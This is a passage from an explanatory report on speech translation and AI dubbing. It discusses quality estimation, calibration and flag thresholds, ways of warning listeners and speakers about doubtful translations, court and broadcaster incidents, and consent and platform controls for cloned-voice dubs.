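Asking narrower questions may work better than asking for an overall verdict. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,750 exchanges in which an English speaker made a request to a Portuguese speaker through speech translation. Users rated only about half as usable. Question answering, in which software checks whether the translation gives the right answers to questions about the message, predicted these ratings much better than standard quality scores did.

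For the doctor's sentence, the question could be whether the treatment is certain to help. The answer is no based on the Spanish, but yes based on "This will help some patients". Such a check finds only the errors its questions cover.

### How reliable is the quality score?

Two translations can both score 85, even though one resembles thousands that the estimator learned from and the other is unlike any of them. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, address this with Instant Confidence COMET, which outputs a quality score ŷ and also ê, a prediction of how far off that score is. In training, where the human score y is known, the model minimises

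(y − ŷ)² + β(|y − ŷ| − ê)²

The first part of the training objective rewards accurate quality scores. The second, weighted by β, rewards accurate predictions of the error in those scores, ê. Suppose people gave a translation 60 and the model gave it 85, with ê at 5. The actual error was 25, so training raises ê for similar cases. The second part adjusts only ê, so the model can't improve its result by distorting the quality score.

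In a test on 116,000 segments from eight language pairs, the best version's predicted errors had a correlation of 0.228 with the actual errors, and its quality scores were about as good as an ordinary COMET model's. An older method runs the estimator many times, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures how much the scores vary. With 100 runs, that method reached a correlation of 0.333, but it took 100 times as much computation and its quality scores were worse.

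A correlation of 0.228 is too weak to reveal much about a single sentence, but it is more useful for sorting a large batch, because the scores with the lowest confidence were typically wrong by more than 20 points. A company that dubs recorded lectures could send the sentences with those scores to a translator. A low score with a small predicted error is a reason to correct or flag the sentence, while a large predicted error is a reason to have someone else check it.

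### When the recogniser mishears

In speech translation, either the recogniser or the translation component can be wrong, and an estimator that examines only one of them will be too confident. Suppose the recogniser gives "podría" a probability of 55% and "podrá" 45%, and passes on "podría". If "might" has a 95% chance of being the right translation of "podría", the chance that it matches what the doctor said is only

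0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52

Someone who checked the translation against the transcript would see 95%. Keeping the recogniser's probabilities and combining them with the translation model's is an easy improvement for any cascade, but the resulting estimate is only as good as those probabilities.

*SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024) was the first thorough study of this problem. One of its examples is a Spanish recording about Carpanedo, who took part in two individual races of the "campeonato" (championship). The English translation said that "Calpaniado" took part in two races "of the camp". A separate recogniser transcribed the recording and made the same mistakes, writing "Calpaniado" and "campamento" (camp). A text estimator compared the translation with this transcript and scored the translation 0.93 out of 1. An estimator that worked directly from the audio scored it 0.50 and marked both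 mistakes as major. Running a second recogniser is therefore a weak safeguard if it tends to mishear the same words as the first.

On average, using audio helped much less than this example suggests. On English talks translated into German, the audio estimator's correlation with human ratings was 0.509, compared with 0.503 for the best combination of a recogniser and a text estimator. Text estimators given correct transcripts reached 0.580. Text estimators were also slightly better at locating errors, though the audio model had no training in that task.

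### Estimating quality from audio

Later work has improved on those results. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely estimators' rankings of translations matched people's, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 100 (identical rankings). COMETKiwi scored 34.6 with correct transcripts and 28.6 with automatic ones, in which about a quarter of the words were wrong. A general model that accepts sound and text, retrained for the task, scored 40.1 from audio alone. Adding an automatic transcript raised its score to about 45, despite the transcript's errors.

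Some estimators hardly use the recording. Züfle and colleagues tested this by replacing each source with a random, unrelated one, which should ruin the scores. COMETKiwi lost 24.9 of its 34.6 points. A new audio-only estimator lost only 3.1 of its 20.1, so it must have relied mainly on the translation. An estimator like that would not flag "This will help some patients", because the sentence is good English.

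None of the estimators could reliably judge tone. Züfle and colleagues tested them on ContraProST, a prosody test, and on whether the translation's grammar matched the speaker's gender. No estimator that took audio as input did reliably better than chance on either test. Some of the models encoded information about intonation and emotion, but their scores did not use it. If a dub turns the doctor's question into a claim, these tools cannot be relied on to flag the error.

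HydraQE is the newest of these estimators. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) report that in official results from IWSLT, the speech-translation competition, it reached an agreement of 29.1 on the same kind of scale, compared with 22.7 for SpeechQE. COMETKiwi scored 28.5, but it used correct transcripts, which a real dubbing system would not have.

HydraQE's training may leave it poorly prepared for lost hedges, such as when "might" becomes "will". Because human ratings of speech translation are scarce, its developers also trained it on good translations they had deliberately damaged, for example by deleting a sentence or replacing 40% to 60% of the words. They avoided small changes like this because altering one or two words can transform the meaning or barely affect it, which makes it hard to assign a score automatically.

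Recordings also have to be cut into segments before anyone can score them. According to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, text-based estimators become less reliable when software makes the cuts. Züfle and colleagues found a segment of audio containing only the word "Right" paired with the German for "approaches symmetric, right?" The words "approaches symmetric" look like an addition when compared with that audio, although the speaker had said them a moment earlier.

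### From a score to a flag

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 passages, about 180 of them are correct. A system that gets only 140 of them right is overconfident. A quality score is a different measure, so a score of 85 does not mean that a translation has an 85% chance of being right.

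A developer can calibrate a confidence score by having people check a large sample of passages, grouping the passages by score, and recording the share in each group that was wrong. But if 5% of all passages are wrong, a system that assigns 95% confidence to every passage is perfectly calibrated and still can't distinguish the wrong passages from the right ones.

The system also needs a threshold, the level of doubt at which it raises a flag. Let p be the probability that a passage is seriously wrong, M the harm of missing a serious error, and F the harm of a false alarm. A flag is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

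p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, as it might be for a drug dose, the system should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are equally harmful, as in a travel video, the threshold is 50%. These thresholds make sense only if the system's error probabilities are calibrated.

Thresholds do not carry over easily between settings. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, introduced a task in which software decides whether a translated segment is free of errors. A segment counts as error-free if annotators gave it a score of at least 85 and marked no errors in it. The organisers warn entrants to check before applying the 85 threshold to scores from other sources, because it depends on how the annotators used the scale.

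### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 5 of the 100 segments in a talk are seriously wrong, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. On average, it flags 4 of the wrong segments and 9.5 of the others, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. False alarms outnumber the errors caught because the talk has 19 times as many segments without serious errors as with them.

The table varies the number of errors, and the last row uses a stricter threshold that catches fewer errors but raises fewer false alarms.

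| Wrong segments per 100 | Errors caught | Sound segments flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 7% |
| 5, with a detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags 2% | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 61% |

As translation improves, a flag from an unchanged detector becomes less likely to mark a real error. A company that upgrades its translation model needs to reset the detector's threshold, or listeners will get almost as many warnings as before even though the dub is much better.

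The flags in the second row are still informative. A flagged segment has a 30% chance of being seriously wrong, while only 1 of the 86.5 unflagged segments is seriously wrong. The flags greatly help a human reviewer, who can check 13 or 14 segments instead of 100, but they are less helpful to a listener who can't check anything.

Detecting subtle errors this well would also be an achievement. The alignment check caught 77% of Vasileva and Sim's small additions but wrongly flagged about a third of the correct translations.

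### Severe errors and languages with little data

Lavie and colleagues tested whether the worst translations are the easiest to catch, using translations that a person had scored below 10 out of 100. The F1 scores below show how well a second person and the best automatic tool for each language identified them.

| From English into | Second person | Best automatic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
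| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

These figures overstate how well the tools perform, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each one after seeing the answers, and some tools had access to a correct human translation. A tool could probably have scored 76%, the lowest score for Arabic, by flagging every translation. For Russian, the second person rarely confirmed the first person's judgments, so the tools' slightly higher score is not evidence that they are better than people.

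Many of the failures in the first three languages would also matter less, or be more obvious, in speech. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, which makes no difference when a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. Others produced standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which an Egyptian listener would notice at once.

Fluent translations that have little to do with the source are more dangerous, and Lavie and colleagues list them among the major weaknesses of current tools. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tried to counter this by training HydraQE on unrelated sentences, each scored zero. This should help with translations that are entirely invented, but it may not help with a dub that gets only one verb wrong.

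Trained estimators also tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little data, and these scores vary more. A single threshold for all languages could therefore give Bhojpuri listeners too many warnings. A lower threshold for Bhojpuri would not fix the ranking, because the scores agree poorly with people's judgments about which translations are worse. In Maasai, where annotators often marked entire segments as wrong, a second annotator had an F1 of 93% for locating errors, compared with 35% for the best tool.

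For speech, the shortage of data extends to major languages. The HydraQE team and Züfle and colleagues compared their estimators with human ratings only for English speakers. Han and colleagues included Spanish speakers, but generated the quality scores with software. For most of its languages, YouTube dubs into English rather than from it. To choose a reliable threshold for Thai speakers dubbed into English, a company would first have to pay people who know both languages to rate a large sample of dubs.

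## Telling the listener and the speaker about doubt

When a system finds a doubtful passage, it can warn the listener, the speaker, or someone who knows both languages. Listeners usually can't check the passage. Speakers know what they meant but can't tell whether the translation is accurate. A bilingual reviewer can compare the translation with the original, but most videos and calls don't have one.

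| Method | Who finds out, and when | Cost in attention | Could people take it for the speaker's own doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General label | The listener, before or beside the whole recording | Almost none | No, but it singles out no passage |
| Marked words in captions | The listener, as the words appear | A glance for each mark, and eyes on the screen | Yes, if the mark doesn't show that the translation is in doubt |
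| Separate voice or sound | The listener, just before or after the passage | Under a second for a tone, about two for a short sentence | Yes, if the voice resembles the speaker's |
| Original audio | The listener, during or after the passage | Up to the length of the passage again | No |
| Two readings | The listener, in place of the passage | A longer sentence and an open question | Yes, if the speaker's voice gives both |
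| Request to rephrase | The speaker, before the listener hears anything | An extra turn in the conversation | The pause may sound like hesitation |
| Silence | Nobody | None | The gap may sound like hesitation |
| Human interpreter or translator | Both people, before or during the conversation | A wait, sometimes a long one | No, if the interpreter speaks in their own voice |

### What a general warning can't do

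In 2020, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began showing machine-translated subtitles with the live stream of its English-language channel, eventually in nine languages. It warned viewers in notices that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete. On February 10, 2025, an employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles of a report about a Japan–US summit used the name "Diaoyu Islands" for the Senkaku Islands. Japan controls these islets, and China claims them under the name Diaoyu. NHK ended the whole service that day, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), and a review of earlier subtitles turned up similar mistakes.

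The notices were accurate but of little use. They applied equally to a weather forecast and a territorial dispute, so viewers had no reason to doubt this name in particular. The subtitles were also still NHK's statements, and one read "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", which meant Japan's national broadcaster was using China's name for the islands. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that unstable translations made the service inappropriate for NHK and that the broadcaster urgently needed its own system (AI Incident Database, *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report*, 2025).

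A flag on the passage might not have saved the service either. "Diaoyu" is the ordinary name in mainland Chinese text, so the translation model probably assigned it high confidence. A fixed list of approved names would have been better protection than any warning.

### Marking words on the screen

Captions can mark individual doubtful words. Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience*, tried this with 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Sri Lanka, who read captions of their lessons through augmented-reality glasses. During the design work, one student had complained that a stray letter in the middle of a sentence was distracting, and another had asked for errors to be marked to avoid confusion.

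The researchers compared red squiggly underlines, emoticons, italics, bold type and no marks. The students rated the squiggly lines clearest, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for emoticons and 2.6 for italics. Emoticons were about as easy to notice as squiggly lines, but more students found them distracting. In a translation, a worried face beside "might" could also seem to show how the doctor feels. People know the red squiggle from word processors and are more likely to take it as a comment by the software.

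These ratings show which marks students liked. The researchers did not measure whether the students understood the marked sentences any better.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, measured performance, though with hearing people and without translation. They first tested how well the confidence scores of nine speech recognisers identified errors in 90 English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and flagging caught 36% to 64% of the errors.

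Thirty-six native German speakers then corrected German transcripts while listening to the audio, which they could not replay. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47% without marks, 48% with about 4% of words marked, and 45% with 13% to 21% marked. None of these differences was statistically significant. With the lighter marking, people were more likely to correct an error if it was marked, but they presumably overlooked more of the unmarked ones.

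The recordings averaged 466 words in three minutes. At that rate, marking 4% of words puts a mark on the screen about every ten seconds, and marking 13% to 21% puts one up every two or three seconds. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten called them irritating and seven said they had come to ignore them. Kuhn and colleagues report that deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers in earlier caption studies reacted similarly. Those viewers liked the idea of confidence marking beforehand but found it neither useful nor disruptive in practice, and some came to prefer plain captions.

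Colouring every word is more demanding still, because a viewer would have to interpret a new shade several times a second. Park, Farooq and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks*, built a demonstration that shows words translated with high confidence in cool colours and doubtful ones in warm colours, but they did not test it on users. The colours come from token probabilities, so they also mark a word as doubtful when the alternatives are harmless synonyms.

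### Telling the listener aloud

Someone listening to a podcast or looking at a patient can't read captions at the same time. Suppose a speech recogniser can't distinguish whether a doctor said "sesenta" (60) or "setenta" (70) milligrams. A system could speak both readings, but in a clone of the doctor's voice, "sixty or seventy milligrams" sounds like a range the doctor considers acceptable. A clearly different voice could instead say, "Sixty or seventy. The recording is unclear."

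Giving a listener two possible readings is worthwhile only when they would lead to different actions. A listener doesn't need to hear that the doctor said either "might" or "could", but a nurse who hears two possible doses knows to ask which one is correct.

A short tone interrupts less than a spoken sentence, but listeners have to learn what it means, and in a video it may sound like part of the soundtrack. Making a notice seem to come from a different place than the speaker can help listeners tell the two apart. *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025) examines how a distinct voice and an apparent location affect listeners' sense of who is talking. It also describes an earlier system that preserved the direction of translated speech, making it easier to understand in noisy places. A meeting tool could have its notices come from a place where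 no participant seems to be sitting.

Playing the original won't help a listener who knows no Spanish check the dose. But it is the best remedy when the doubt is about tone, because a listener can often hear that a mother is crying without understanding her words. News programmes often leave the original faintly audible under the whole translation of an interview. This takes less time than replaying passages, but it makes the translation harder to hear.

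It is dangerous to leave out a doubtful passage, such as "except during pregnancy", without telling the listener. If a system has to omit something, it should show a notice on the screen or play a sound in the gap.

### Giving the speaker something to check

It is often better to warn the speaker than the listener, because the speaker can say the sentence again. But it is hard to find evidence useful to a speaker who doesn't know the target language.

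Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of feedback on machine translations. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each person saw 20 English sentences with machine translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided first without feedback, then again after seeing one of the four kinds.

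One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish, and another read a short assessment by a language model. A third saw the Spanish translated back into English. The fourth saw a table of questions about the English sentence, answered once from the original and once from this back-translation. Matching answers were in orange and differing ones in blue.

| Feedback | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong | Wrong decisions left uncorrected | Mental burden (1–7) |
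|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 4.94 |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.00 |

All the methods except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. The highlights marked possible problems in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read, and participants found them the most tiring method to use. The written assessment was easier to use, but it led more people to abandon a correct decision than any other method. The difference between the question table and plain back-translation was too small to be statistically reliable.

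Participants could study written text for as long as they liked, unlike a person in the middle of a conversation. The errors were also artificial, and most groups remained better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones. A creator reviewing a dub before publication is in much the same position as these participants, so dubbing tools would sensibly include a table of questions about the video's main claims. The questions should cover hedges as well as names and numbers.

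The audience of a dub needs something other than back-translation. Ki and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit people who know only the target language, because they can't compare it with the original.

Speakers tend to be too optimistic without such help. Attanasio and colleagues had 174 English speakers who couldn't read Portuguese rate Portuguese machine translations of their own recorded requests. The speakers then learned how a Portuguese speaker had answered questions about the request and what a bilingual checker had concluded, and rated the translation again. Average ratings fell in all three groups, from 4.06 to 3.87 out of 5 among white Americans, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black Americans, and from 3.76 to 3.35 among native speakers of Hindi.

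A live conversation has no bilingual checker, but the speaker can check the listener's understanding by asking a question. A doctor learns more by asking "How many tablets will you take tonight?" than by asking "Do you understand?" The answer comes back through the same translation system and may also be mistranslated, but a wrong number will at least prompt the doctor to ask again.

### Back-translation and the Kansas traffic stop

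On September 21, 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, a driver who spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting testified that he asked to search the car and that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

The US District Court for the District of Kansas examined the question in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* in June 2018. Google Translate translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back as "Can I find the car?" "Buscar" usually means to look for something whose location is unknown, but the car was a few steps away. A Spanish speaker asking to look inside it would more naturally use "registrar".

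Wolting did not run this check at the roadside. The back-translation came up later, as evidence in court. If he had seen "Can I find the car?" at the time, he might have typed "Can I look inside your car?" instead.

The back-translation was also inexact. Languagehat's *Google Translate Flunks in Court* notes that the Spanish is closer to "Can I search for the car?" A tired officer could easily miss the "for". Because "buscar" often becomes "search" in English, the software could just as plausibly have returned "Can I search the car?", which would have hidden the error completely.

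A back-translation can therefore mislead in two directions. Below, a Spanish-speaking doctor checks three possible English renderings.

| Original | English rendering | Back-translation | What the doctor is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creo que esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes | This will help some patients | Esto ayudará a algunos pacientes | Rightly, that both hedges have gone |
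| No es coser y cantar | It's no walk in the park | No es un paseo por el parque | Wrongly, that the English is about a stroll |
| Esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes | This can help some patients | Esto puede ayudar a algunos pacientes | Wrongly, that the English is still tentative |

In the last row, "puede" covers both "can" and "may", so the Spanish restores a doubt that the English had lost. Back-translation also tests only the words, so a doctor reading one can't tell that the English voice stressed "some" or turned a question into a statement. One advantage over a check against the transcript is that the doctor remembers saying "podría" and will notice if a recognition error has produced "podrá".

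Back-translation performed well on dangerous errors in an earlier experiment, although translators have long warned against it because of this noise. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. The physicians first judged 28 sentences without help. Then 35 of them judged the same sentences with back-translations, and the other 30 with a label from a quality-estimation model, such as "retains most of the meaning".

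The labels raised the physicians' average score from 11.2 to 19.6 on a measure that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident mistakes. Back-translation produced no significant improvement overall, but it worked better than the labels on the most harmful mistranslations. When the Chinese translation garbled the doses of two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation rightly held the sentence back, compared with 53% of those with a label. For a sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

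The labels failed on some dangerous sentences because the model misjudged them, rating two of the nine translations with at least moderate clinical risk as consistent with the original. Only 31% of one group and 23% of the other correctly judged a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin.

Physicians' confidence in the tools did not match these results. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 2.6 for the quality labels and 1.6 for back-translation. The translation and quality models are now old, but it still makes sense to use both kinds of evidence, because a busy doctor can use a score to notice that something is wrong and a back-translation to see what it is.

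### Marking the speaker's own words

Even a good back-translation doesn't show the speaker which word to change. In *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, Sible and Chiang (2025) describe an English-to-German tool they built that highlights English words that may be mistranslated and suggests replacements. They had in mind a tourist who needs to ask whether a dish contains an allergen and can't read the German question.

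A translation model represents each source word as a list of numbers. The tool measures how much the probability of the German translation would change if those numbers changed slightly. In mathematical terms, the uncertainty of a word is

U = |∂P/∂x₁| + |∂P/∂x₂| + … + |∂P/∂xₙ|

Here P is the probability of the German sentence given the English one, and x₁ to xₙ are the numbers that represent the word. A large U means the translation is sensitive to this word, and the tool highlights any word whose U is above a set threshold.

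In one example, a user enters "Japan's official monitors confirm the blooming of the country's first cherry blossoms." The model mistranslates "blooming" as the German verb "blühen" instead of the noun "Blüte". The tool highlights "blooming", "cherry" and "blossoms". Selecting "blooming" brings up five alternatives, including "flowering", which the user can try without knowing any German.

The highlights are unreliable. The best F1 score for finding mistranslated words was 0.19, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two methods that start from the German words and trace them back to the English. GPT-4o supplied the labels for this evaluation. Sible and Chiang did not test the tool with users.

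The tool's suggestions also need care, because it looks for words that the model represents similarly, and these can differ in strength. A speaker who accepts "will" as a replacement for "might" removes the hedge before translation begins.

For speech, this method requires a transcript and a pause, so it suits a scripted video or a conversation in turns better than a lecture. A live system could ask the speaker a narrower question, in their own language and only in their ear, such as "¿Sesenta o setenta?" The speaker answers in a second, and the listener never hears a wrong dose. The listener needs some sign that the system is checking, because a silence before the number could make the doctor seem unsure of it.

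### Do people ignore flags or believe them too readily?

Some of Kuhn and colleagues' participants came to ignore the marks. In a recent experiment with translated speech, people did the opposite.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people French audio with an English machine translation of each sentence. A separate model then answered a question about the passage using only the English. Participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation, but each replacement reduced their reward. In a four-sentence passage, they earned nine points for a correct answer after one replacement, six after two, and none after four. They lost six points for a wrong answer.

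| Help given | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People who saw highlights got the most answers right but had the lowest score, because they often replaced any sentence that contained a highlight. The software also found these errors using a correct English version, which a real product wouldn't have, so ordinary flags would probably do worse.

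The transcript gave the best balance on average, mainly because it helped people with intermediate French. People with basic French did slightly worse with the transcript than without help, while highlights raised their accuracy from 63.8% to 68.8%. This evidence is weak because each group had only four or five people with basic French, but they resemble the audience of a dub more closely than the fluent participants do.

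Whether this overreaction matters depends on how easily the listener can check what was said. Asking a patient to repeat a dose takes seconds, but the viewer of a recorded lecture can't order a professional translation, so a flag may leave that viewer with a doubt they can't resolve.

Evidence is mixed on whether flags damage trust in good translations. Participants in Kuhn and colleagues' study rated the transcripts 5.9 out of 7 without marks, 5.8 with light marking and 5.4 with heavy marking, but the differences were not statistically significant. Physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study, however, handled good translations better with quality labels than with back-translations, whose odd phrasing can make a good translation look wrong.

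The objection is strong against frequent marks that say only "uncertain", but much weaker against a rare flag that identifies the problem and suggests what to do, such as "The dose is unclear. Ask whether it is 60 or 70." Dubbing companies should send most flags to the creator or a reviewer before publication, when a false alarm does little harm. Listeners should see the few remaining flags that could affect a decision, especially those about numbers, names, negation and warnings.

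Ordinary products seem to lag behind the research. Han and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that feedback on translation quality was "not available in generic translation apps" and that research on it had dealt almost entirely with text. Their remark does not cover dubbing tools or meeting software, but the labels on YouTube's dubs and Meta's translated Reels apply to a whole video.

### When a human should take over

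The Kansas court accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search. Consent had to be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court excluded the drugs as evidence. Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, but he hadn't known one was available.

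Cruz-Zamora indicated nine times during the stop that he did not understand, by one interpreter's count. At one point he seemed to repeat a translated question about his licence as "Do you have a driver for the license?" Software could treat repeated confusion as a reason to offer a human interpreter, even if its confidence score is high.

The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody kept the typed questions or their translations, so the court couldn't tell what he was agreeing to when he said yes. A product for police or hospitals should save the original words with their translation so that someone who knows both languages can check them later.

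Some high-stakes sentences don't need live translation. In the Pennsylvania stop that rpstranslations describes, the trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his car but used Google Translate instead. A translation app could store approved translations of such sentences and offer them whenever someone types or says something similar.

Regulators can also require human review. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule on discrimination in health care under the Affordable Care Act. It required a qualified human translator to review machine translations in some cases, including when the text was critical to a patient's rights or benefits, or when accuracy was essential. A translator can review a discharge sheet or a finished dub before anyone receives it. This isn't possible in a live conversation, so an interpreter has to replace the software when consent or a dose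 depends on what is said.

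## Consent and control over one's translated voice

Agreeing to AI dubbing and approving a particular dub are different decisions, although a single setting can cover both. Some creators agree to dubbing and later find that a dub is wrong. A bilingual reviewer may also confirm that a doctor's English dub is accurate when the doctor never agreed to have their voice copied.

### Four permissions

A dub that copies the speaker's voice and alters the speaker's mouth movements needs up to four permissions, and one person can't always give all of them.

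| Permission | What it allows | Who can reasonably give it |
|---|---|---|
| To translate | Putting the doctor's words into English | The doctor or whoever owns the rights; for public statements, often nobody has to |
| To clone the voice | Speaking the English in a copy of the doctor's voice | The doctor |
| To alter the face | Redrawing the doctor's mouth to match | The doctor |
| To publish this rendering | Releasing one particular English version | The doctor, with help from someone who knows both languages |

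Speakers have the weakest claim to a veto over translation. Newspapers translate ministers' statements without asking, and a minister with a veto could keep embarrassing remarks from foreign readers. Copyright in a script or lecture usually includes control over its translation, with exceptions for uses such as quotation, but a publisher or broadcaster may hold that right instead of the speaker.

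Cloning a speaker's voice or altering their lip movements requires the speaker's own agreement because translation needs neither. Subtitles or a narrator can tell an English-speaking audience everything a minister said. A cloned voice adds the impression that the minister said it in English, and only the minister can fairly agree to that.

Nobody can approve a particular translation before it exists. Approval also lapses when the wording changes, so a creator who approved a dub in March has not approved a version that Google regenerates in June. A doctor who knows no English can agree to publish an English translation of their words, but that agreement is little evidence that the translation is accurate.

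### Guests, borrowed clips and old recordings

Suppose the doctor is a guest on someone else's health podcast. The podcast's owner controls the channel and so decides whether to dub the episode, whether to alter the speakers' lip movements and when to publish. Google describes controls for a channel, a video or a language, but not for one speaker within a video. To honor the doctor's objection to an English dub, the owner has to withdraw that dub for everyone in the episode.

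Meta's tool raises the same problem. It supports up to two speakers in a clip, according to YugaTech's *Meta rolls out AI translation for Facebook, Instagram Reels*, and the second speaker may be a friend or customer who never saw the translation setting.

Consent is harder to establish for old recordings. Google may generate dubs for videos that creators published before the feature existed. A guest who signed a release in 2019 allowing use "in all languages" probably pictured subtitles or a voice actor. Similarly broad wording has already caused disputes in film. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, discusses in its *FAQs on AI* contracts whose small print lets producers use a performer's "simulated likeness and voice". The union considers such terms void but had no arbitration ruling to confirm this when it wrote the FAQs.

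A commentator's video may include clips of people with no connection to the channel, such as a minister giving a speech or a bystander describing an accident. YouTube won't automatically dub a video that contains copyrighted content, which may keep some of these clips from being dubbed. But that rule protects the owner of the footage, so it doesn't help a bystander who appears in footage the commentator owns.

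People who have died cannot consent, and their families may disagree about what they would have wanted. Under SAG-AFTRA's contract, a producer must seek consent from the performer's authorised representative, usually the estate. If the producer can't find one, the union can decide, but only after confirming that the producer tried every reasonable way to do so.

A podcast host could avoid most of these problems with a better release form. Guests would decide separately whether to allow translation, use of their voice, and use of their face, so a guest who refuses voice cloning could still agree to subtitles. The form would also name the languages and give guests a way to see each dub and object to it.

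### YouTube, Meta and X compared

The three companies made different choices about who has to act before a translation reaches an audience.

| | YouTube's dubs | Meta's translated Reels | X's translated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On for eligible creators | Off until the creator turns it on for a Reel | On for readers |
| Check before publication | Optional | Preview available | No author setting reported |
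| Correction | Creator can unpublish, delete or supply another dub, but not edit | Creator can remove the translation; Facebook Pages can replace it | No author setting reported |
| Notice | "Auto-dubbed" in the description | A tag on the Reel | A "Show original" option |
| Audience's choice | Switch tracks, or list languages to hear in the original | Turn off translation or lip sync | Turn off translation one language at a time |

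YouTube creators who want to check a dub before it is published have to select "Publish manually". The preview and transcript are available only on a computer. Creators can't edit the dub, so a doctor who finds "will" where the original Spanish had "might" can't correct the word. Changing the video's declared language makes Google generate the dub again, but that helps only when the declared language was wrong. Otherwise the doctor has to leave the error in place, remove the whole track, or pay for a replacement.

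Turning off AI dubbing on YouTube affects only future videos, so a creator has to delete existing dubs one video at a time (Lee, 2026, *How to get rid of that annoying AI dubbing on YouTube*). A channel with several hundred videos and a dozen languages could have thousands of tracks to remove.

Meta asks creators before it translates their voices. TechRepublic's *Meta's Dubbing Rollout Ties Into Long-Term AI Language Push* (2025) describes creators selecting "Translate voices with Meta AI" before publishing and previewing the result. The process was much the same in July 2026, according to Metricool's *Meta Expands AI Voice Translation for Reels to 5 New Languages*. Slator's *Creators Now Get Free AI Dubbing on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that Facebook Pages can also upload up to 20 of their own dubbed tracks for a Reel and replace them after publication. A company with a bilingual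 employee can therefore fix a bad sentence by recording a new track.

Meta's switch still combines two permissions, because turning on translation also turns on the imitation of the creator's voice. Lip sync is a separate choice. YouTube also has a separate box for lip sync, which it offers only to selected channels, but its help page lists none for Expressive Speech.

Meta's August 2025 launch of AI voice dubbing for Reels excluded the EU, the UK, Brazil, several other countries, and the states of Texas and Illinois, according to Particle.news' *Meta Rolls Out AI Voice Dubbing for Reels on Instagram and Facebook*. Both states restrict the collection of voiceprints, which may be why Meta left them out. If so, biometric data laws delayed cloned dubs there more than any translation law did. Metricool describes the feature as available worldwide a year later.

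X's automatic translation doesn't reproduce anyone's voice or face, so it raises only questions of translation and publication. X extended the feature worldwide in early April 2026, soon after launching it. Readers can turn it off for themselves, but an author's reputation depends on what other people see. Even if Modi had turned off every translation on his own account, other readers would still have seen Grok's invented accusation against the Maldives.

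### What viewers complained about and what changed

The first viewers to complain about YouTube's automatic dubbing were mostly people who hadn't needed it. heise online's *YouTube auto-dubbing*, written after YouTube expanded the feature in December 2024, reported that people with German internet addresses heard a tinny synthetic voice in place of the original, sometimes at one and a half times normal speed. They had to stop each video and switch audio tracks, and even paying subscribers couldn't turn dubbing off permanently.

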